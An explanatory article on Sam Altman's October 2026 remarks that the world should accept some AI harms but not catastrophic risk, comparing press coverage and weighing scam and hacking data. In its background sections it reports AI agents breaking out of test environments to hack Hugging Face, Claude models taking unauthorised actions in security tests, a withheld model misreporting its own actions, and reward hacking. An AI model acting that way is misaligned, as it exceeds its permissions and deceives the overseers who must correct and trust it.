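# Sam Altman's line between tolerable AI harms and unacceptable catastrophic risk (October 2026)

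## The interview and the months before it

In an interview that Politico published on 4 October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world should accept some bad things from artificial intelligence in return for its benefits, but not catastrophic risk. He was answering a question about where OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from that of its rival Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (2026). Over the summer, AI systems from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers, and five days before the interview appeared, the industry's leaders had signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House.

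### The people, the companies and the outlet

Altman, 41, co-founded OpenAI, which builds and sells access to large AI models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company's best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman is also a familiar figure in Washington. He met President Donald Trump privately at the Republican midterm convention in September (Forster, 2026, *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*) and attended a state dinner at the White House later that month.

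Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them largely to businesses. He and several colleagues left OpenAI to start the company. He was already warning publicly about AI in January, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which he wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently.

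The two companies compete for customers and sometimes for staff. Nolan (2026) called them bitter rivals in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* and noted that both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Each therefore had a financial stake in how the public and lawmakers judged the danger of its products.

The interview appeared in Decoded, Politico's technology policy project. *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) reported that the project would draw on nearly 50 journalists in capitals from Washington to Brussels. It consists chiefly of a daily newsletter and a podcast, which both launched on Monday 5 October. Politico recorded the Altman interview for the first edition. Brendan Bordelon, a senior technology reporter at Politico and one of the newsletter's four authors, conducted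 it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026).

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The newest version of ChatGPT runs on one, while a laptop's spam filter runs on something far smaller. A model that leads the field in spring may no longer be a frontier model by winter. The term matters for the argument about rules because an Anthropic spokesperson, replying to Altman, told Politico that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (2026).

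An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as running code or using websites. A plain chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon writes a list of them. An agent goes to the airlines' sites, compares fares, fills in the passenger's name and pays. If the agent gets the date wrong, it buys the wrong ticket, whereas the chatbot would only give wrong information.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also includes responsiveness to human oversight in its definition. If a man asks his AI assistant to get his inbox down to zero and it deletes every message without reading any, it has done what he asked but is badly aligned with what he wanted. Such behaviour can arise from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries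 things and receives a numerical reward for success. The model can learn to get the reward in a way its trainers never meant, for instance by cheating on the test that measures its success. Researchers call this reward hacking. Nolan wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their reinforcement learning set-ups as one source of the summer's problems.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses AI as a tool. A swindler who has a chatbot write messages that imitate a bank's is misusing it, however well the chatbot follows instructions. Misuse is already common. Criminals use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to attackers who lack the skill to build their own, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a large scientific review of the field.

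Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a shopping agent might keep placing orders through an account it opened elsewhere after its owner has told it to stop and cancelled the card. Loss of control differs from misuse mainly in that no one needs to intend the harm. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the same scientific review describes autonomous systems as especially risky because they leave people less chance to step in and limit the damage.

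### From June to October 2026

The events that led up to the interview fall within about four months.

- June: Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in the same month over fears that hackers could exploit them, as Fatimah noted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in a closed environment had found a way onto the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had described the attack a week earlier, without yet knowing whose agents were responsible.

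- 18 August: OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold.

- Start of September: Anthropic said that it too had paused some training, for several weeks, after two incidents of its own. In one of them a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

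- 3 September: The news site Axios published an interview in which Altman said the coming generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

- 12 September: Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Altman agreed the same day, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

- 28 September: OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in the company's words it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor at keeping to authorised tasks and at reporting its own actions, as Kanchwala explained in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

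- 29 September: Technology executives signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on safety standards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company in Altman's absence.

- 4 October: Politico published Altman's interview.

### Altman's warning in September

In the weeks before he spoke to Politico, Altman explained his thinking about danger most fully in the Axios interview. It took place on 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where G20 technology ministers were meeting. OpenAI was about to release a model named Astra, and Altman said the company had far more capable ones coming soon. He said models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities, and "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

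He also suspected that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", which means a finished and capable model may have to wait until the company has the means to control it. Altman offered this as a forecast ("I suspect") and named no test that a model would have to pass, though The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* read it as a promise to release more slowly than capability allows. The forecast did match what OpenAI was doing. The company had already paused training in August, and before the month was out it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

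Altman told Axios that people should not project all sorts of things onto one incident, the Hugging Face breach, and based his case for caution instead on the rate of progress and the reach of the new models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who now leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", went further in a memo he had just published on what he called userless agents. He predicted an almost pure case of loss of control, in which AI systems' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would sit in no single place where a person could shut them down.

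The rest of what Altman said in Chapel Hill was more cheerful. He told Axios he did not want to "go too doomer" (a doomer is someone who expects AI to end in disaster). He thought things had gone better so far than people had expected and that the tools for dealing with the risks were improving. On stage with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, he described OpenAI's people as "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism, and he insisted that people, not AI, should run the future. In a second interview, which Axios published four days after the first, he said there had never been a better time to start a company, since anyone with Astra now had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

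The Next Web saw OpenAI as managing two audiences. On this reading, the optimism was for a public that had turned against AI in the polls. The warning made OpenAI look like the responsible operator just after its own agents had attacked another firm, and warning about its own products made the company harder to legislate against. The article also noted that Axios has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which Axios disclosed. This is a fair reason to read the interviews with some care, but it doesn't show that Altman's worry was insincere, and a company that wanted only to look careful had easier ways to do so than pausing its training.

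### Why the question was pressing that week

By early October, the argument about how much harm to accept from AI was no longer hypothetical. Models under test, at least one of which OpenAI had not yet released, had attacked Hugging Face, and another company's staff had to deal with it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Berkowitz wrote that this was the week the public became aware of the debate over AI safety.

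Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Congress had yet to pass a law on AI, so no federal law defined which risks were unacceptable. California required developers to publish their safety plans and report any loss of control of a model, and OpenAI had announced its support for that law in August. Forster described the White House accord as relying on the companies to police themselves. Trump, who had called people raising safety concerns "Traitors", said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, judging the model against its own standard. So when Altman said which harms the world should tolerate, he was one of a handful of people whose companies were, for the time being, largely deciding the matter themselves.

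Many of those companies' employees were uneasy with this arrangement. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

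After all this agreement, a reader in Washington could reasonably wonder what OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about, so Bordelon's question was a natural one. Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace and, like Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as staff. OpenAI had also followed Anthropic in supporting stricter state laws, according to the part of Politico's report that Slashdot reproduced. The midterm elections were a month away, and anger over data centres was already an issue in them. Stanciuc noted that on the Monday Decoded launched, New York's city council was to hear sworn testimony about safety from OpenAI and three other AI companies.

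## What Altman said and how it was reported

Bordelon asked Altman how he differs from Amodei. Altman made several statements in reply, and the one about accepting some bad things made the headlines. The quotations below come from outlets that reproduced the interview. Slashdot reprinted a long passage of Politico's article, and Fortune quoted from the podcast, so each has remarks the other lacks.

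### The exchange, statement by statement

"I think there's a lot of daylight," Altman began, meaning a wide gap between the two positions. Nearly every outlet reported his next sentence. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) has the longest version, in which Altman described a difference "between us and some of the stricter AI safety people" and said OpenAI believes that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return "for the benefits of this technology and people having the agency". By agency he seems to have meant people's power to decide for themselves what to do with AI, since he also spoke of agency over the future.

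Most outlets dropped the words about stricter safety people. The passage on Slashdot, for example, goes straight from the question about Amodei to "we believe". In the longer version, Altman contrasts OpenAI with an unnamed group that may include Amodei, while the shorter version reads like a description of what Anthropic rejects. Malmén (2026), in *Altman*, a summary for the Swedish news site Omni, reported that OpenAI's philosophy differed from Anthropic's on this point. That reading is natural because Bordelon had asked about Anthropic, but Altman's sentence doesn't amount to a claim that Anthropic would tolerate no bad things at all.

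Altman then said that the "lighter touch regulatory stance" OpenAI advocates comes with accepting that some harm will occur "as society figures out the resilience". Resilience is society's ability to absorb, repair and learn from harms that nobody prevented. When a new kind of scam appears, for instance, banks learn to recognise it, refund some of the victims and change how they check payments. Altman's phrase does not specify how long this adjustment will take or who will bear the losses in the meantime.

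Altman also said he would not take a deal that promised "no major hacks", "no misuse of this technology" and "zero scams", because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude more" good with AI than bad. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times as much good, but he probably didn't intend a calculation. He introduced the comparison with "I think", and it is hard to see how the harm of a scam and the benefit of a faster diagnosis could be measured in the same unit.

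That sentence describes only the benefit of the deal. His remark about a single laboratory shows the drawback. Altman said he understood, though he disagreed with, people who expect AI to become so dangerous "that a single lab in San Francisco should have it", keep anything bad from happening and "figure out how to dole out the benefits". He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He was rejecting safety achieved by keeping the public out, so he might still accept a way of stopping scams that left access unchanged.

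Politico took the remark about a single lab as an allusion to Anthropic. According to the passage on Slashdot, Altman was referring to an accusation by technology advisers close to Trump that Anthropic was engaged in regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Altman doesn't name a company in the quoted words, and the San Francisco location doesn't identify Anthropic, because OpenAI is there too.

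In another podcast remark quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman said that shutting people out "also is a way that this can go horribly wrong", since they would lose the power, the benefits and the "agency over the future they should have". The word "also" suggests that he had another disaster in mind too, which Quiroz-Gutierrez took to be losing control of AI. Altman had made the same pairing three weeks earlier, when he named losing control of alignment and concentrating too much power as two dangers that could derail AI, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026).

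Fortune also quoted Altman as saying to "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand" in exchange for the benefits, liberty and agency, but "don't accept, like, the really catastrophic risk". A bounded risk is one with a worst outcome of limited size, from which people can recover, though this is an interpretation of Altman's phrase, not his own definition. Politico reported that he rejected "the really catastrophic risks" and counted "a serious loss of control to AI" among them. According to Politico, he "later added" this, so he stated the limit some time after the sentence about bad things.

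The exact order of Altman's other remarks is uncertain. TechSpot puts the remark about resilience directly after the opening, while Politico puts the one about a single lab before the one about hacks and scams. Reporters often rearrange quotations, so neither order is certain to match the recording.

The conversation also covered the White House accord and Trump's order to rename AI "superintelligence", according to Stanciuc. TechSpot reported that Altman called Elon Musk a bully but said he would still work with him. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015, and the two have since fought in court.

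### Which outcomes fall on which side

Altman's statements amount to a rough sorting of outcomes. The table gives the words on which each placing rests.

| Outcome | Where Altman put it | Basis in his words |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and misuse | Tolerable | He would refuse a deal that promised "zero scams" and "no misuse" |
| Major hacks | Tolerable | He named them in the same refused deal |
| Risks that are both bounded and understood | Tolerable | "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand" |
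| A serious loss of control to AI | Not tolerable | One of "the really catastrophic risks" |
| One lab holding the technology and sharing out the benefits | Not tolerable | "A completely unacceptable trade-off" |
| Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered | Not placed | He mentioned "major hacks" without naming a culprit |
| A brief or minor loss of control | Not placed | He rejected a "serious" one |
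| A limited risk that nobody understands well | Not placed | It meets one of his two descriptions and fails the other |
| Job losses and other gradual harms | Not placed | His examples were hacks, misuse and scams |

The word "tolerable" can mislead here, because rejecting a promise of zero scams doesn't set an acceptable number of scams or mean that companies may stop fighting them. A city that allows cars accepts some road deaths but still sets speed limits. Altman's words are compatible with either a strict or a lax policy against fraud.

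Avoiding one of the two outcomes Altman rejected makes the other more likely. Keeping AI in very few hands would make misuse rarer and might make the systems easier to watch, but it would shut out nearly everyone else. Releasing everything to everyone would have the opposite effect. Someone who feared only one of these outcomes could choose a simple policy, but Altman rejected both. He is willing to accept scams and hacks to keep AI from being limited to a few people, and he hopes to do this without bringing about the other outcome.

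The outcomes Altman did not classify include the events that had made the question urgent. When an AI agent breaks into another company without being told to, a failure of control has led to a hack, and Altman's words are consistent with classifying the event as either.

### Differences between the transcriptions

The published quotations differ in wording but not in meaning. Fortune kept filler words such as "like" and "kind of", which Politico left out. TechSpot quotes Altman describing "an accepting of the fact" that bad things will happen, while Forster, in the Daily Beast, has "an acceptance". Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, moved a dash in the passage about orders of magnitude and shortened the list of harms before it.

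Two other differences in wording matter a little more. Fortune and the Daily Beast quote Altman as rejecting catastrophic "risk", while Politico has "risks". The plural makes loss of control one catastrophe among several, whereas the singular could mean a general level of danger. Politico's reporters joined the two quoted phrases with "including", and Forster with "such as". Both therefore treated loss of control as an example, so the category could include other catastrophes that Altman didn't name in these quotations.

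The other variant arose in translation. In Politico's article, Altman says other people think AI "is going to get so powerful" that one lab should hold it, and that he disagrees with them but understands them. In Malmén's Swedish version, he simply disagrees that AI *is* so powerful and dangerous. The translation omits his sympathy and turns a forecast into a claim about the present. A Swedish reader could conclude that Altman had played down the danger of today's models, which he didn't do in this remark.

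### The headlines

Fortune, The Next Web, Futurism, Fox Business, SiliconANGLE and the Daily Beast all left the limit on catastrophic risk out of their headlines. Fortune included it in the story's one-line summary and quoted it in the text. The Next Web and the Daily Beast also included it in their articles. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, Wheatley (2026) recast it as advice that regulators should identify the "really catastrophic risks" and guard against those while leaving people free to experiment. Malmén's summary included the case for accepting harm and the objection to a single lab, but not the limit.

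Altman said that the world "should accept" some bad things, which is a recommendation, but several headlines presented it as a necessity. Fortune used at least four wordings for its story, and in three of them the world "has to" or "must" accept bad things. Two of those three also dropped the word "some", including one about "the 'bad things' being done with AI", which could be taken to mean all of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez used "should" in the story's first sentence. The headline in Fortune's index of its Altman stories also uses "should", and the newest entry there dates from 9 October, so the editors may have gone back to Altman's verb.

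According to Wheatley's headline, people "need to accept" that bad things will happen "if they want AI". This is closer to the interview than it looks, because Altman did say, in the remark about resilience, that "some bad things are going to happen". But he was describing a consequence of light regulation, and the headline makes it a condition for having AI at all. Futurism went furthest with a headline in which the world will have to "Suffer for the Glories of AI" (Tangermann, 2026). "Suffer" and "glories" are Futurism's words rather than Altman's.

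The Next Web's headline mistakenly put "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, although the sentence that Stanciuc quoted in the article has "some bad things happening". Kanchwala's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, in India's Free Press Journal, did the same and attributed the whole phrase to Altman. "Harm" is a fair paraphrase, but putting it in quotation marks could lead other people to repeat words that Altman isn't known to have used. "Harm from AI" also blurs a distinction that matters for his position, between harm that people do with AI, such as scams, and harm from AI that has escaped control, which he put on the unacceptable side of his line. Stanciuc did tell her readers that The Next Web had not seen the full interview.

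Fox Business misreported Altman's position on slowing AI development. Its headline, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026), is a reasonable summary, but the description published with it had Altman "pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower AI development". Altman had backed that call on the day Amodei made it, and Politico's article mentioned his support before the disagreement. In the interview, he opposed restricting who may use AI. The slowdown concerns how fast companies build their next models, and a company can train its next model more slowly while selling the current one to anybody who wants it. The page's browser title is also wrong to describe AI's benefits as justifying "risks to public access", since Altman was defending risks taken for the sake of public access.

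The Daily Beast's headline, "AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation", characterizes Altman's remark without reporting what he said. Forster's article is much more informative. It presents the refused deal at length and the limit immediately afterwards. A photo caption in the article describes Trump, "like Altman", as pushing for a "lighter-touch" approach. This comparison obscures a large difference, since OpenAI had endorsed a state safety law in August and Trump had attacked tougher controls.

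Politico framed the story differently again. In the passage excerpted on Slashdot, it described two companies whose positions were converging. OpenAI's lobbyists had recently endorsed a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading AI companies to embed outside safety evaluators. "Despite the convergence", Politico wrote, Altman tried to set his company apart. In that context, his remark about bad things looks like an attempt to distinguish OpenAI from a rival. Most of the later coverage presented it as a general statement about what humanity should tolerate, which makes it sound much colder.

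### What reporters added

Some of the views attributed to Altman were reporters' own conclusions. The clearest example is TechSpot's article, which opens by listing "the potential end of humanity" among the bad things of AI and then gives Altman's advice as just accepting them. This presents human extinction as a harm he would tolerate, although the same article later quotes his refusal to accept catastrophic risks. TechSpot also counted mass job losses, noise from data centres and the loss of critical thinking among the bad things that had already happened. They may well belong there, but Altman's quoted examples don't include them.

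Tangermann wrote that Altman argued "we should effectively give the AI industry a pass" while its models break into foreign governments. The quotation that follows is about hacks, misuse and scams, and doesn't mention models acting on their own. If such a break-in counts as a serious loss of control, Altman had ruled it out as a tolerable harm. Tangermann may be right that Altman's position would lead to such break-ins in practice, given how often OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, but he presented this criticism of Altman's argument as the argument itself.

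Wheatley's paraphrases, by contrast, make Altman sound more systematic than he was. In one, Altman warns companies against "keeping AI under control at all costs", which is hard to reconcile with his refusal to accept a serious loss of control. Wheatley may have meant control over who gets the technology, which would be consistent with the rest of the interview.

Other additions are milder. Stanciuc and Malmén both reported that Altman wants AI to stay open to the general public. His remarks support this, but he rejected only the extreme of keeping AI in a single lab and didn't say how broad access should be. Selling a model only to a few thousand vetted hospitals and universities, for example, would avoid that extreme without opening the model to the public. Quiroz-Gutierrez supplied the phrase "middle ground" and the image of drawing a line at catastrophic risks. Altman himself gave two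 instructions, one about what to accept and one about what not to accept.

### Comments outside the interview

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment on the remarks. Altman made related comments in two other interviews that appeared at about the same time, although neither was presented as a correction. He told Fortune's Alyson Shontell that he would not accept a one-in-ten chance of AI killing people before the decade ends, and Fortune described the Politico remarks as a "tone shift" by comparison, according to Sunil.

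The other interview was with Vanity Fair. Altman said there that rivals' open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", and he suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves. So he expects many more of the hacks that he told Politico the world should put up with. His suggestion also gives some idea of what he means by resilience, part of which OpenAI would sell. His remarks also hint at a limit to the access he was defending, since OpenAI can oversee people who use a model through its own service but not those who download one.

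## Which harms count as bounded and tolerable

Altman advised people to accept risks that are bounded and understood, but he defined neither term. The definitions matter because they would determine which risks he thinks the public should accept.

### Two tests for a risk

To be bounded, a risk must have a limited worst case, allow for recovery, and cause damage that doesn't spread. A kitchen fire in a well-insured, detached brick house meets these conditions, but the same fire in a row of timber cottages may burn the whole row.

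Here, a risk is understood if someone can estimate how often the harm occurs and how large it is. Motor insurers, for example, can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but they know roughly how many will and what the repairs will cost, and they set premiums accordingly.

A risk can pass one test and fail the other. Engineers may have a fair estimate of how often large dams fail, yet the worst failure could drown a town. Conversely, a new kind of scam may take a few hundred dollars from each victim, but nobody knows how many victims there are. Altman's words leave such cases open, but requiring a risk to pass both tests seems safer, since it is hard to be confident that the worst case is limited without knowing a fair amount about the risk.

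Psychologists found a similar pair of qualities when they asked people to rate hazards. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, reviewed surveys in which lay people and experts judged a wide range of activities and technologies. Two factors, how much dread a hazard evokes and how well people understand the risk, accounted for much of the pattern. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly lay people wanted it regulated, whereas experts seemed to look mainly at expected deaths per year. Altman is therefore sorting AI's dangers much as the public sorts dangers in general.

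AI companies' safety documents do little to make the terms precise. A risk tolerance is a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, and according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), no AI developer had explicitly set one. Ten months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for defining its tolerance. The company had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining "severe", and had promised to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level without specifying that level. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so an aircraft designer can check whether a design meets the standard.

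### Scams, misuse and hacks

An individual scam is bounded from society's point of view. Victims can usually lose no more than they own or can borrow, banks sometimes refund the money, and one person's loss rarely causes another's. But Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man, identified only as Simon, who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. Few retired people could ever earn back that much, so such a loss may be permanent even though it barely affects national statistics. Erin West, a former prosecutor who founded the nonprofit Operation Shamrock, said in the same article that the aftermath of a scam might be even worse than the scam itself.

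Understanding the risk of AI-enabled scams depends on how well the scams can be counted. The most detailed American figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from victims. Its report on 2025 was the first in the centre's 25-year history with a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The table combines figures from IC3 itself with figures from its report cited in PPC Land, HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

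| Reported to IC3 in 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| Fraud carried out online | About 453,000 | Over $17.7 billion |
| Complaints that referred to AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | | $8.6 billion |
| Investment fraud linked to AI | | $632 million |
| Data breaches, other than breaches of personal data | | $435 million |

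The AI figures depend on whether victims noticed that AI was used. Someone who mistook a synthetic voice for a real one would have no reason to mention AI, and better fakes are more likely to go unnoticed. Some victims may also have wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary scam, but the undercount is probably the larger error. According to iTnews, the bureau said its AI totals could be too low, and SecureWorld described them as a minimum.

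Complaints that referred to AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all internet crime. AI may make fraud more effective, but the difference could also arise because investment fraud, which tends to cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for about 70% of the AI-linked losses.

Other estimates are far higher. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans at $148.2 billion in 2025, or $1,009 per household, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation started from the FBI's data, and both its total and its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud are about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it scaled everything up by the same factor. If so, the AI-fraud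 estimate allows for victims who never complained but not for those who complained without realising that AI was involved. Fortune cited a record $15.9 billion in reported scams, along with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

An insurer would struggle to set a premium from these numbers. AI-enabled fraud is common and costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the true figure could be many times larger. The data also lag behind the technology. The FBI published its 2025 data in April 2026, and the models Altman was talking about in October couldn't have been involved in those complaints. AI-enabled scams therefore pass the first test fairly well, at least for society, and only partly pass the second.

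Ordinary misuse is harder to judge because the category is broad. It includes fake product reviews, which a website can delete, and sexual images of children, which nobody can reliably recall once they circulate. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 400,000 reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*. The figures count tips rather than victims or images, and many tips don't establish what part AI played. Such a steep rise probably reflects a real increase in misuse as well as changes in reporting, but the count can't show how large that increase was.

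Altman presumably didn't have such images in mind when he refused to promise "no misuse", but his phrase covers them. Companies may not have a much clearer idea of what "misuse" includes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Major hacks fit the two tests worst. Altman mentioned them together with scams, but they are a much weaker example of a risk that is bounded and understood. Some hacks are bounded, as when thieves copy a retailer's customer list and the retailer replaces everybody's passwords, but others spread. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread through corporate networks to companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. That attack needed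 no AI, and it cost more than twenty times the data-breach losses in the table. A year without such an attack therefore gives little idea of what a bad year would cost. AI is also changing what attackers can do, and AI agents that nobody had told to attack carried out some recent break-ins.

### The argument for accepting the harm

Altman's remarks about the deal he would refuse amount to a short argument:

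1. Broad access to AI brings far more good than bad.
2. Preventing all of the harm would require severe limits on access.
3. Therefore the world should accept the harm.

He supported the first premise by predicting that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. This is a comparison of amounts, and the natural way to picture it is as a count of good and bad acts. Counting them is not the same as weighing them, though. Suppose people use an AI system a million times. In 999,000 cases the use does good worth 1 unit, and in the other 1,000 it does harm that costs 10 units. The net result is a large gain:

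999,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 10 = 989,000

Adding a single event that does 10 million units of harm turns the balance into a loss of 9,011,000. The ratio of good acts to bad ones barely moves, from 999:1 to 998:1, so someone who looked only at the ratio would notice almost nothing.

The large event may never happen. If its probability is *p* for every million uses, the expected result is 989,000 − 10,000,000*p*, which is positive if *p* is below about one in ten. If the event is a thousand times worse, *p* must be below about one in ten thousand. The number of harmless uses so far is a poor guide to whether the probability is that small, especially for an event that no earlier model could have caused. The calculation stops working for an existential catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of such an event would appear to be infinite, in which case even a negligible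 probability outweighs every finite benefit.

This is a problem for the first premise on its own, but Altman also excluded catastrophic risk, which resolves much of the problem. If there is a limit to how much harm one act can do, then the number of harmful acts limits the total harm. With 999 good acts for every harmful one, the good outweighs the bad unless the average harmful act does more than 999 times as much harm as the average good act does good. So the premise is plausible for bounded harms but unsupported for the rest. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether major hacks count as bounded harms.

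For scams, the premise probably holds. The FBI received 22,364 AI-linked complaints in a year, with losses of about $40,000 each. If there were only a thousand good uses per scam, each would have to be worth $40 to make up for the loss, and many chatbot answers are worth much less. But tens of millions of Americans use these systems, many of them daily, so there must be far more than a thousand useful answers per scam, even if the complaints severely undercount scams.

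Some of AI's benefits don't depend on broad access. A hospital could still use AI to read scans if people had to verify their identity before cloning a voice. Some of the harm would also remain under narrower access, since criminals can download open models. Deciding on a particular restriction therefore requires knowing how much good and how much harm it would remove. That can't be determined from AI's total benefits and harms, even if one is much larger than the other.

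Altman's second premise is true, but mainly because it is about preventing *all* harm. Even a complete ban on AI wouldn't eliminate scams. Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI, and even if the true share were five times as high, most fraud would still not involve AI. But almost nobody in the debate is asking for zero harm. The practical proposals would reduce harm, with some drawbacks. For example, without shutting the public out of AI, a bank could hold a large first payment to a stranger for a day, or an AI company could look for accounts that generate thousands of near-identical messages from a supposed grandson in trouble.

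The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Suppose access does far more good than harm and nobody could prevent all of the harm without ruining the benefit. That would justify accepting whatever harm is left after sensible precautions, but not all the harm that occurs now, some of which may be easy to prevent.

### Tolerable and acceptable

Safety regulators have dealt with this gap for decades. The modern discussion owes much to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear power. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he tried to measure how much risk society puts up with in exchange for benefits. He assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, records of deaths and benefits from existing technologies show what people will tolerate.

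According to Slovic and colleagues, Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. Starr also concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts about a thousand times more risk from activities people choose, such as skiing, than from hazards others impose on them, such as preservatives in food.

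The first finding fits Altman's position, since he expects enormous benefits, but the second complicates his appeal to agency. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice chooses the risk, while a woman who gets a scam call in her grandson's cloned voice may never have used AI. Many of the harms Altman listed fall on people like her, and the freedom he wants to protect belongs largely to other people. Whether anyone may accept such a risk on her behalf is a separate question about consent, but if Starr was even roughly right, the public will tolerate scams far less than mistakes by tools it chose to use.

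The figure of a thousand is too rough to rely on, and Starr himself didn't treat his results as rules. In January 1970 he wrote to Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford scientist and newspaper columnist who had discussed his paper, that he had made no attempt to "establish or advocate social value criteria" and that the analysis was approximate and exploratory. Later surveys also complicated his account. Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe affect what people will accept. They also report that people consider the current risks of most activities too high, so people aren't necessarily content with the risks society lives with.

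Starr also saw that harms with the same total can be unequally bad. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that he described a way of valuing harm in which each further day of disability for the same person counts for more than the last. One person disabled for a year is then worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. By the same reasoning, Simon's loss of $800,000 is worse than a loss of $800 for each of a thousand people. A policy that accepted many small scams but put most of its effort into preventing ruinous ones would take account of this difference, and Altman's comparison of good and bad could do so too if he gave ruinous losses more weight.

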